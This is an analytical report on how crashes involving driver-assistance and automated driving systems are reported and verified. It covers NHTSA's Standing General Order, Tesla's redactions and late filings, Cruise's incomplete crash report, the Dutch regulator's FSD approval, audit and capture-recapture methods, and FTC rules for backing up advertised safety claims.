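Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required developers in the United States to report certain crashes, including serious ones, within days. They don't have to publish their mileage. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, and most outside analysis starts from them, including the IIHS study of Waymo and much of the criticism of Tesla. But NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and it is much better suited to that than to measuring safety.

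### How a crash becomes a federal report

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice on extending the order, puts the number at 106, including carmakers, equipment makers and operators. Owners don't have to report anything. If an openpilot user crashes and tells nobody, the carmaker and comma.ai may never find out.

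A company must report a crash on a public road once it receives "notice" of it, even if it hasn't confirmed the account. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. The rules also count collisions between other vehicles as crashes if the automated car allegedly contributed, for instance by braking suddenly. The federal reports can therefore include cases that Waymo's published comparison omits because nothing touched its car.

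The system must also have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or during it. At 60 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 30 seconds, compared with about 130 metres in the five seconds Tesla uses for its statistics. NHTSA defends the longer window on the grounds that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the system are driving. The system didn't necessarily cause a reported crash, since the rule also covers crashes that drivers cause after switching it off.

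Whether a company must report also depends on the damage and the type of system.

| What happened | Driver-assistance system (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days of notice | Report within five days of notice |
| A vehicle needed a tow, but none of the above happened | No report | Report within five days of notice |
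| There was only property damage, and the automated car hit something, was the only vehicle involved, or was in a crash likely to cost over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the following month |
| Another vehicle hit the automated car and did $1,000 of damage or less | No report | No report |
| There was a near miss or a traffic violation, but no impact | No report | No report |

Crash-reporting rules are stricter for automated driving systems than for driver-assistance systems because automated systems do all the driving. The two sets of reports therefore can't be compared directly. For example, if a Waymo and a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) each scrape a bollard, only Waymo has to report it.

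### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The current thresholds took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the worst crashes, had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, and had to file each month even if they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often took several days to follow up on the one-day reports anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about especially noteworthy crashes. The new rules also no longer require reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. A drop in reported minor robotaxi crashes after June 2025 may therefore be due to the rule change rather than better driving.

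Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting reports like these. NHTSA invited comments on a three-year extension in March 2026 and received 14, most of which supported the order but proposed changes. On 26 May it announced that it would keep the order unchanged and asked the budget office to approve the extension. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which could reopen the debate.

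NHTSA rejected requests to exempt Level 2 systems, because reports about them had informed numerous investigations, and to extend the five-day reporting deadline. It also rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and detailed traffic data to the reports, and to require independent verification.

### Why the counts are not rates

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Michigan Public (2022) reported that when NHTSA first released the crash data, in June 2022, it warned against using them to compare carmakers. NHTSA's current guide, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, says the counts are not adjusted for exposure.

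One crash can also appear in several records. A company files a new version when it learns something important, and a second company must report the same crash if it has different information. NHTSA adds an identifier to link these records, but the link can fail if the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. NHTSA's summary of its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot lists 702 entries from four kinds of source, which came to 467 crashes after the agency removed duplicates. The IIHS researchers had to do similar cleaning before calculating anything.

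Companies differ in how they learn of crashes, a problem that is easy to miss. Suppose two carmakers each have 200 reportable crashes. One receives data automatically from its cars and learns of 190, while the other waits to hear from customers and lawyers and learns of 40. The first company will look nearly five times as dangerous.

Carmakers can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when investigators contacted the company. Ford already collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't set up that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify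 crashes. This would remove an advantage that the order now gives to companies that don't look for crashes.

### Tesla's 207 crashes in May

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (July 2026) counted 207 crashes in May in which a Tesla had been using one of its driver-assistance systems. This was a monthly record at the time, and more than in the whole of 2021. The figure covers crashes that happened in May, regardless of when Tesla reported them. An earlier version of the data showed only 68 for the month, partly because it ended on 15 May. June and July have since broken the record, with 209 and 236 crashes respectively, according to Lambert's *Tesla's record month* (2026).

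A count of 207 reported crashes could reflect very different levels of safety, depending on how far the cars drove. If Teslas drove 400 million miles with these systems on in May, they had one reported crash every 1.9 million miles. If they drove 1.6 billion, they had one every 7.7 million.

Dividing the 207 crashes by Tesla's running total of FSD miles wouldn't give a valid crash rate, because the count also includes crashes involving Autopilot, and there is no matching public figure for Autopilot's miles. Even with the right mileage, the rate wouldn't be comparable with Tesla's own rate for major collisions, because the federal criteria also cover crashes in which someone went to hospital but no airbag deployed.

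Electrek found 826 crashes in the first half of 2026, up 73% from 476 a year earlier. This increase also doesn't show whether the crash rate rose, because the rate would have fallen if miles driven with these systems grew by more than 73%. The change in reporting rules makes the growth look slightly too small, because for most of the first half of 2025 the order still covered Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow.

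Electrek acknowledges that the crash rate may be falling, but blames the record count on drivers who have stopped paying attention. Studies of driver attention make that plausible, but a rising count can't show it. Electrek also notes that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reported Level 2 crashes. This is probably partly because its cars are unusually good at reporting them.

### What Tesla redacts

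Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report as confidential business information: the system's version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative of what happened. According to Electrek, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its 3,763 crash reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla has told regulators that it would suffer "financial harm" if the data became public.

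In Maryland on 12 July 2026, a Tesla Model 3 turning left failed to give way to an oncoming motorcycle, state police said, and three people died. Tesla confirmed in its report that a driver-assistance system was on and that the car was turning left at 20 mph. Because the three fields were redacted, Lambert had to identify the crash by comparing the remaining details with public accounts. Readers still can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD, or whether the driver or the software began the turn.

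Lambert identified three other fatal crashes in July in the same way. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

The reports also obscure the number of deaths. This is a fault in the form, which records only the most severe injury in each crash, and not in Tesla's redactions. According to 凤凰网's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026), which summarises Lambert's findings, at least seven people died in the four July crashes, but the reports add up to four deaths.

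Tesla lists the severity of most of its crashes as "Unknown", which may reflect a lack of information rather than further concealment. A car's data can show within seconds that an airbag has deployed, but not whether someone went to hospital. Companies must update a report if they learn more, but NHTSA says they don't have to seek out more details.

If a crash narrative contains a trade secret, such as how the software classified an object, that would justify removing a sentence, but hardly the whole account of a collision that police and witnesses also saw on a public road. Tesla has shown that it can release such accounts. In May 2026 it disclosed details of 17 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis, as Jinju Hong reports for Digital Today.

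NHTSA says the law bars it from publishing information covered by a proper confidentiality request until its chief counsel has ruled on the request. It can therefore reject a request, and Senators Markey and Blumenthal have asked why it doesn't reject Tesla's. They exaggerate when they write that Tesla may redact "all details", since the month, city, speed and type of manoeuvre can remain public. But readers most need the three missing fields to work out what went wrong.

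### Reports that arrived months late

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists about 2.6 million vehicles as covered by the inquiry. The agency had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, although the order then required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. According to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*, some reports arrived in one large batch and others a few at a time.

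Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said the problem had been fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). This could be a partial defence, because the reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice, not from the crash. But notice includes data the company receives from its vehicles, so the outcome may depend on whether the data was delayed before or after it reached Tesla.

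NHTSA followed up on 10 October with a formal letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Electrek described the investigation as still under way in July 2026, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. Tesla's explanation may be true, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether Tesla has now reported every crash it should have. Late reports also make the latest months look safer than they were, so analysts should wait before treating a monthly total as final.

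### Proposals for more data

Several proposals would add the missing exposure data. The *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Markey introduced in January, would make companies report their miles every month by model, major software version, county and type of road, and say whether anyone was in the vehicle. They would also have to report "unplanned stoppage events", when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane or interferes with emergency services, public transport or roadworks. NHTSA would have to publish the data and couldn't weaken the requirements for ten years. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

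The bill would let analysts calculate crash rates from mandatory data for the first time, but not compare the rates with a Level 2 system on and off. It limits the monthly data for these systems almost entirely to driving with the system on, presumably to protect drivers' privacy. Tesla could therefore remain the only source for the crash rate of its manually driven cars.

In their letter, which the Office of Senator Markey released on 16 June 2026, the senators urge NHTSA to go further by collecting the data and methods behind companies' public safety claims and requiring reports of traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. As an example of harm without a crash, they cite a news report in which officials said five Waymos had blocked first responders during a shooting.

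State officials are more concerned about the $1,000 threshold. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argue that if another driver hits a robotaxi, the robotaxi may still have failed to notice the danger and move away. Several such collisions with little damage could reveal a defect before a more damaging one does. The association overstates the gap because it assumes that a crash must pass both the damage test and the test of who hit whom to be reportable, whereas under NHTSA's reading either is enough. But low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi still go unreported unless they meet one of the more serious criteria.

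### NHTSA's case against collecting more

NHTSA answers that the order is an early-warning system, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency needs enough information to decide which crashes to investigate, and can then ask the company for its mileage. It argues that requiring independent verification first would delay reports while evidence disappeared, and that it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints.

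The Autopilot investigation supports the agency's view of what the order does well. Of the 467 crashes that NHTSA counted, 421 came from reports under the order or in the media, and only 12 came from owners' complaints. Investigators could look for a shared cause without knowing how many miles the cars had driven.

Mileage would help NHTSA decide what to investigate. Suppose a fleet has 60 crashes in 300 million miles with one software version, then 60 in 200 million with the next. The crash count hasn't changed, but the rate has risen by half. An agency that asks for mileage only after it becomes suspicious could easily miss the increase.

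NHTSA's objection about burden is stronger for some companies than others. The agency estimates that companies together spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the current order, at a cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. Counting miles could cost a carmaker much more if its vehicles don't record when the system is on. For Tesla and Waymo, which already publish mileage, the extra cost should be small. A near miss is also harder to define than a crash, and a vague rule could produce thousands of useless reports.

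Mileage data could also mislead, because people would probably rank companies without allowing for where their cars drive, as they did with California's disengagement reports. But people already rank companies by crash counts, which are even more misleading. Separating the miles by road and county would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the bill doesn't require data on the time of day or the weather.

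### Reporting duties in Europe and Britain

European approval rules rely more on manufacturers to monitor their own systems. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers automated driving systems, and UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events to the approval authorities. The EU rules also cover events other than crashes, such as a system operating outside its permitted conditions. However, there is no public file of individual crashes like NHTSA's.

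Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to vehicles that the government authorises as self-driving, so it gives no crash data on systems that a human must supervise. It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish annual reports. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents in order to learn from them, without assigning blame. A company that withholds safety information commits an offence in some circumstances. The regulator can act on traffic violations even if there is no crash. The Act leaves later regulations to set much of the detail about what companies must report.

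### What an incident report should contain

A useful report would keep the American order's speed and public access, and add what is missing from the cases above.

| Part of the report | What to include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One permanent number for the event, shared by every update and every company | Counting each crash once |
| Notice | How the company learned of the event, with the dates of the event, the notice and the report | Finding late reports and companies that don't look |
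| System | Name, exact software version, and whether the car was within its operating conditions | Separating Autopilot from FSD, and one release from the next |
| Control | When the system switched on and off, its warnings, and the driver's actions over at least the last 30 seconds | Applying a five-second or a 30-second rule to the same crashes |
| Circumstances | Place, time, type of road, weather and speed | Matching the event to miles driven in similar conditions |
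| Harm | Everyone killed or injured, the severity of each injury, and any airbag deployment | Counting people as well as crashes |
| Narrative | What each road user and the system did, with only specific trade secrets removed | Understanding the cause and repeating the situation in a test |

The same form could cover serious events that don't involve a crash, but each type of event needs a clear rule for when to report it and its own measure of exposure. Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure to stopped school buses, because a car could drive 1,000 miles without meeting one.

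| Event | Trigger for a report | Exposure to record |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | The car enters the junction after the light turns red | Junctions with traffic lights that the car crossed |
| Passing a stopped school bus | The car passes illegally while the bus has its stop arm out | Stopped school buses the car met |
| Blocking an emergency vehicle | Responders have to wait, drive around the car or move it | Emergency vehicles the car met, and hours in service |
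| Getting stuck in a traffic lane | The car can't continue without help | Miles driven, by type of road |
| Near miss | Someone has to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision that the system was about to cause | Miles driven, by type of road |

For a supervised system, companies should also report cases where the driver stepped in to prevent an error, such as by braking to stop the car from running a red light. Otherwise the data would leave out faults that an attentive driver corrected, as crash data does.

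A car's own logs won't show every event. If the software mistakes a red light for a green one, it will record an ordinary trip through the junction. NHTSA's file on Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones lists one complaint and three social media reports, but none from the manufacturer. To find the events their logs miss, companies would need to combine the logs with police notices and complaints, and have people review a random sample of video from junctions, school zones and encounters with emergency vehicles.

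## Who can check a developer's data, and how?

A company that combined its logs with police notices and complaints would have a much better list of crashes, but outsiders would still have to trust the company that the list was complete. Developers often answer such doubts by citing outside approval, such as a journal article or a regulator's permit. Either can be valuable, even though nobody involved has checked the crash list.

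### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker examines | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of records | Crash and mileage logs, compared with outside records | Missing crashes, wrong mileage, misclassified events | Crashes that nobody recorded; hazards that haven't yet caused one |
| Peer review | The method and reasoning of a paper | Unfair benchmarks, statistical errors, excessive claims | Missing or false data |
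| Regulator's road and track tests | The car itself, in chosen situations | Faults that appear in those situations; breaches of the rules | Rare faults, the crash rate, drivers' habits after months of use |
| Review of a safety case | The developer's argument that the system is acceptably safe, with its evidence | Overlooked hazards and weak reasoning | Bad evidence, unless the reviewer can see the underlying results |

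Suppose a company's cars had 500 crashes last year, but its crash file lists only 400. Peer reviewers wouldn't normally notice, because they judge how the company analyzed the 400 it listed. A regulator's test drivers wouldn't notice either, because the file doesn't affect how the cars drive. A safety-case reviewer might ask how the company learns of crashes, but only an auditor would look for the missing 100.

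Even a complete crash list reveals little about a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A safety case helps with such hazards. In it, the developer breaks a broad claim, such as that the car can carry passengers without a driver, into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. One narrower claim might be that the car never moves off with a person underneath it. A reviewer would ask how the car detects the person, what it does if a sensor fails, and which tests support the answer. The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence.

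### How an audit would work

An auditor needs access to the raw records and the freedom to publish what they show. The work has five steps.

1. Before anyone sees the results, the auditor and the company write down what counts as a crash, when the system counts as on, and which miles and dates to include.
2. The auditor collects crashes from police reports, insurance claims and court cases, and looks for each one in the company's logs. Working in this direction is essential. Checking a sample of the company's own entries can show that those entries are accurate, but it can't find a crash that nobody entered.
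3. The auditor picks cars and days at random, compares odometer readings with the miles the company reported, and compares the car's raw signals with its record of when the system was on. If 300 random car-days contain no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, whether the fleet has 1,000 cars or a million.
4. The auditor reruns the analysis from the raw records and examines what the company left out, such as supposed duplicates and crashes it attributed to manual driving.
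5. The auditor publishes the discrepancies, including any that had made the company look worse than it should, and says which ones the company has corrected.

### Estimating the missing crashes

The second step also allows a rough estimate of how many crashes are missing from both lists. Suppose that the company lists 400 crashes, the auditor's outside list has 200, and 160 appear in both. The company therefore knew about 160 of the 200 outside crashes, or 80%. If it also knew about 80% of all crashes, then

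**estimated total = 400 / 0.8 = 400 × 200 / 160 = 500**

The two lists together contain 440 different crashes, so about 60 of the estimated 500 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 473 to 526. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish are in the next catch.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a crash neither more nor less likely to be on the other, and severe crashes can easily violate this assumption. If a collision destroys the car's transmitter, the company may receive no data. If it also kills the driver, the police may never learn that the system was on, so the crash won't enter an outside list of crashes involving that system. Fifty such crashes would bring the true total to 550, but the estimate would stay at 500 however many there were.

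An auditor can detect part of the problem by splitting the crashes by severity. If the outside list includes 20 fatal crashes and the company has only ten of them, its file is about 50% complete for fatal crashes, even though it is 80% complete overall. The auditor would then multiply the company's overall crash rate by 1.25 but its fatal crash rate by two. To find fatal crashes missing from both lists, the auditor has to check what the car was doing in every fatal crash of that model, whether or not anyone mentioned automation.

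Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the auditor fails to match 20 of the 160 shared crashes because a date or number plate is wrong, the estimate rises to 571 and the company looks worse than it is.

### The Benavides and Cruise cases

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car sent video and sensor data to Tesla within minutes, but when the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. An expert for the victims' side later found evidence of the upload in the car's computer, and Tesla turned out to have the file on its servers. The company denied hiding it deliberately.

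In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. An appeal could change who pays and how much, but is unlikely to change what the expert found in the computer.

Koopman sees the episode as one reason to doubt Tesla's crash rates. After one file was mislaid, a company's statement that it has no record needs to be checked against both the car's log of what it sent and the server's log of what it received. One case isn't enough to tell how many other files are missing.

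Cruise reported a crash but left out the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise had video of this by the next day and tried to play it to officials. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention it either.

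California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted filing a false report about a crash, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. An estimate of how many crashes were missing from the records would not have revealed the problem, because this crash was on every list. An auditor therefore also has to compare a sample of written accounts with the video.

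### What the Dutch regulator tested

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has had much closer access to FSD (Supervised) than the researchers who criticise Tesla's statistics. It approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of work. EU rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, so Tesla needed an exemption.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD. RDW says that it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

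However, RDW seems to have audited Tesla's European test data, and may not have audited the American crash statistics that Tesla advertises. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla sent RDW a link to those statistics in November 2024. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but didn't say whether it had assessed them. EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) reports that the Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that RDW had not relied on Tesla's own safety figures.

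Tesla, on the other hand, says it spent months validating its 2025 collision figures with RDW. Both accounts could be true, but RDW hasn't published findings showing what it validated. RDW also warned in its April statement that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which limits what billions of American miles can show about the European one.

There was much less European evidence. Tesla reported that its engineering fleet had driven 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At the American rate, manually driven Teslas with active safety features would have about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so a system with no added benefit would have a 67% chance of having none. The wording also allows Tesla to exclude crashes it blames on someone else, which its American statistics include.

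The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety evidence, which compared FSD cars driven by its own engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Seven researchers said the FSD sample was far too small to compare crash rates. Tesla therefore relied partly on substitute measures such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of crash risk.

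Tesla's fixed-route tests are more useful because Tesla counted both attempts and successes. In six European cities, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, which implies about 77 failures. Tesla classed none of them as safety-critical. An outsider would need the pass criteria and footage of the failures to judge whether that classification was fair.

### What RDW published

RDW has published its conclusions and the amount of testing, but not the test results. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, has told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe". Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW gave no data for either statement.

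RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with FSD "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's July figures for five European countries show six major collisions in about 65 million km, which would imply about two over the Dutch distance. At that rate, the chance of no major collisions is about 11%, so such a record is plausible, but RDW didn't define "relevant". It now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of annual ones, and publishing the crash counts from those reports would clear this up.

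The emails behind the Reuters investigation also show that Tesla questioned a €365,000 invoice for five months of work, and that RDW offered a less thorough review. The offer doesn't prove that RDW tested less, and RDW says it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently". But a regulator that bills the company it is assessing has a particular reason to publish what it tested and what it dropped.

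FSD may have had even less checking before its release in the United States, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles. In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever independently checked Tesla's safety claim, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Safety Math Draws Senate Demand for NHTSA Review*.

### Owners' messages and other regulators' doubts

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk encouraged customers to press European regulators for approval. Later that month, the Dutch regulator RDW asked customers to stop calling, as EVXL's *Dutch Regulator Denies Tesla’s FSD Approval Claim, Tells Fans To Stop Calling* (2025) reports. Norwegian officials received similar messages, including one claiming that FSD could cut accidents by up to 90%. Several senders cited Tesla's own safety report, so their messages added no independent evidence.

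Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration replied that Tesla's figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics. According to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), a Tesla policy manager apologised to him and wrote that such emails "are usually not helpful for the approval process". The agency later reviewed data from RDW and told drivers that Tesla's published statistics made the cars look safer than those data did.

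Other officials worried about specific behaviour. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that FSD could exceed the speed limit, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Regulators also discussed moose and drivers who evade the phone-use checks. But a Danish regulator thought the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour. Finland's transport agency said that FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted that drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake.

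The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, sent RDW nine questions in April (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed over-reliance after weeks or months of use. Over-reliance that develops over time is especially hard to assess with professional test drivers, who are paid to stay alert.

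By early December twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, but not all of them had tested the system themselves. Slovenia, for example, accepted RDW's certificate without running its own tests, The Next Web reports in *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. France announced its own tests in September after objecting to FSD's speeding and driver monitoring.

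Tesla then tightened driver monitoring, cut the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. These changes are good evidence that outside scrutiny can improve a product even when the public can't see the data. Some of RDW's original results therefore apply to an earlier version of the system.

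As of 5 December 2026, there is no EU-wide approval. A committee of member states may vote on 15 December, and Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months. According to Jakobi, the European Commission has written that everyone involved still thinks technical changes are needed before approval.

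### What outsiders have checked at Waymo

Outsiders have checked more of Waymo's safety record than of Tesla's, but not all of it. Journal reviewers have examined Waymo's method, IIHS has independently classified its crashes, and Swiss Re has compared its insurance claims with those of human drivers.

Waymo still supplies both the mileage and the assurance that no crash is missing. To support that assurance, it cites its legal duty to report, NHTSA's power to investigate, and its cars' sensors. These are good reasons to expect a fairly complete list, especially since people hurt in a robotaxi crash have an incentive to report it. But Cruise had the same legal duty and similar sensors, and its first reports to NHTSA about an October 2023 crash still omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

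Waymo's count of serious injuries has a gap that an auditor could easily close. The company requests police reports for crashes that it initially reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, then counts those in which the police recorded a serious injury or death. This procedure could miss an injury that Waymo first reported as minor but the police later recorded as serious. An auditor should also request police reports for a sample of the crashes that Waymo first reported as causing minor injuries.

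Neither problem is likely to erase Waymo's advantage. If ten more of its injury crashes were actually serious, it would have 13 serious crashes instead of three, still 78% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. If its list contained only half of its injury crashes, the true number would be 366, which is 64% below the benchmark.

Readers have to rely more on the company's word when judging Waymo's safety case. Waymo uses the safety case to decide whether a software version is ready for driverless use, and describes it as an independent analysis of its release process. But a review by a separate team inside the company would be a weaker check than one by outsiders who could see the test results and publish their objections.

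### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing raw logs. A record of where a car went each day can reveal its owner's home, workplace and doctor, and an auditor needs number plates and exact times to match crashes. However, a trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics office, could match the crash records on a secure system and release only totals.

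Trade secrets justify less secrecy than regulators have allowed. RDW didn't explain to Reuters how details of its tests could reveal commercially sensitive information, and Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds, saw no reason to withhold those details. A competitor could learn a lot from Tesla's software or training data, but not much from the number of times a car failed to stop for a pedestrian. RDW has a reason to keep exact scenarios secret before a test, since a developer could train for them, but it could publish them afterwards.

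Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent verification. The university would need access to the raw records, because a company could otherwise hand over an incomplete file. The company could ask the university to remove a specific confidential detail from the report but should not be able to block the findings. Ideally, a regulator would choose the auditor and pay for the work with a levy on developers, so that the auditor wouldn't risk losing a client by finding problems.

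At the disputed invoice's rate of €365,000 for five months, 18 months of work would cost roughly €1.3 million, or €33 for each of the 40,000 Dutch cars. That is a small amount for Tesla, but comma.ai has about 20,000 active devices, so the same work would cost about €66 per device, which is substantial for a $799 product. A small developer could start with a cheaper audit of a few hundred car-days and all the serious crashes in police and insurance records.

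Developers could also make later audits cheaper by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a third party. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the logs, and it changes if anyone alters them. It reveals nothing useful about drivers or software, but an auditor can use it years later to confirm that the company hasn't edited the logs since depositing it. It can't show that the logs were complete, so the auditor would still have to trace crashes from outside records.

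## What must stand behind an advertised safety claim?

An American advertiser needs evidence before it calls a driving system safe, but it doesn't need an outside audit. In a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, reaffirmed that companies must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek, but not as a substitute for the evidence the company should have had before publishing.

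The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of the research, and what experts consider reasonable. Most of these factors point to a high standard for claims about crashes, because a false one could get people killed and a large developer already holds much of the data. The law firm Kelley Drye notes in *Advertising and Marketing Standards* that health and safety claims generally need stronger support than others.

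Advertisers must also support what a reasonable customer would infer from their words. If they mention a particular kind of proof, as in "tests prove", they must have at least that level of proof.

### Customers as evidence

Testimonials don't meet this requirement. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies the law to customers' praise. Under section 255.2, consumer endorsements "are not competent and reliable scientific evidence". A company that publishes a customer's claim about performance needs the same evidence it would need to make the claim itself.

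If a customer sends a manufacturer a review and the manufacturer highlights it on its home page, the featured review is an endorsement in this sense, unlike an ordinary customer's post on their own social media page. By the same reasoning, comma.ai is responsible for any performance claims in the owners' posts on its home page.

The FTC also assumes that readers will see a featured customer's experience as typical. In one example, an advertisement quotes three people whose new heat pumps cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. The company should say what buyers generally save.

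This typicality test works well for heat pumps but badly for crashes. Even if a system crashed ten times as often as human drivers, most of its users could truthfully say "I drove 10,000 miles without a crash." That testimonial would be honest and typical but could still mislead people about safety. The separate requirement for evidence of performance is therefore the one that matters here.

Old endorsements can also mislead. The FTC says that a paint company that changes its formula must check that a contractor who praised the old paint would also recommend the new one before it reuses the endorsement. The same applies to organisations that an advertisement presents as experts. comma.ai's use of Consumer Reports' 2020 ranking to sell a newer device appears to conflict with this advice, unless the company has good reason to think Consumer Reports would still rank openpilot first.

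### Three sample claims

**"Users love it"** is mostly opinion. The FTC gives the example of an advertisement in which three people leaving a cinema say they liked the film. The studio needn't show that most viewers agree, because the audience understands that these are three people's opinions. The phrase is also close to puffery, the legal term for obvious exaggeration or praise that can't be measured, which needs no evidence. But training material from the advertisers' association ANA (2024) warns that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. Next to a crash chart, "users love it" might suggest that they love it because it keeps them safe. "92% of buyers keep it" is an objective claim in any context and needs sales records to support it.

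The claim "Proven on the road" is harder to excuse because it implies that proof exists. Readers could reasonably take it to mean that the system copes with ordinary trips, or that somebody has shown it to be safe, and the advertiser needs evidence for both meanings. comma.ai's mileage and its users' accounts support the first, but the company hasn't published the crash count and fair benchmark that the second would require. The claim "Drivers have covered more than 300 million miles with our devices" would need only accurate mileage records.

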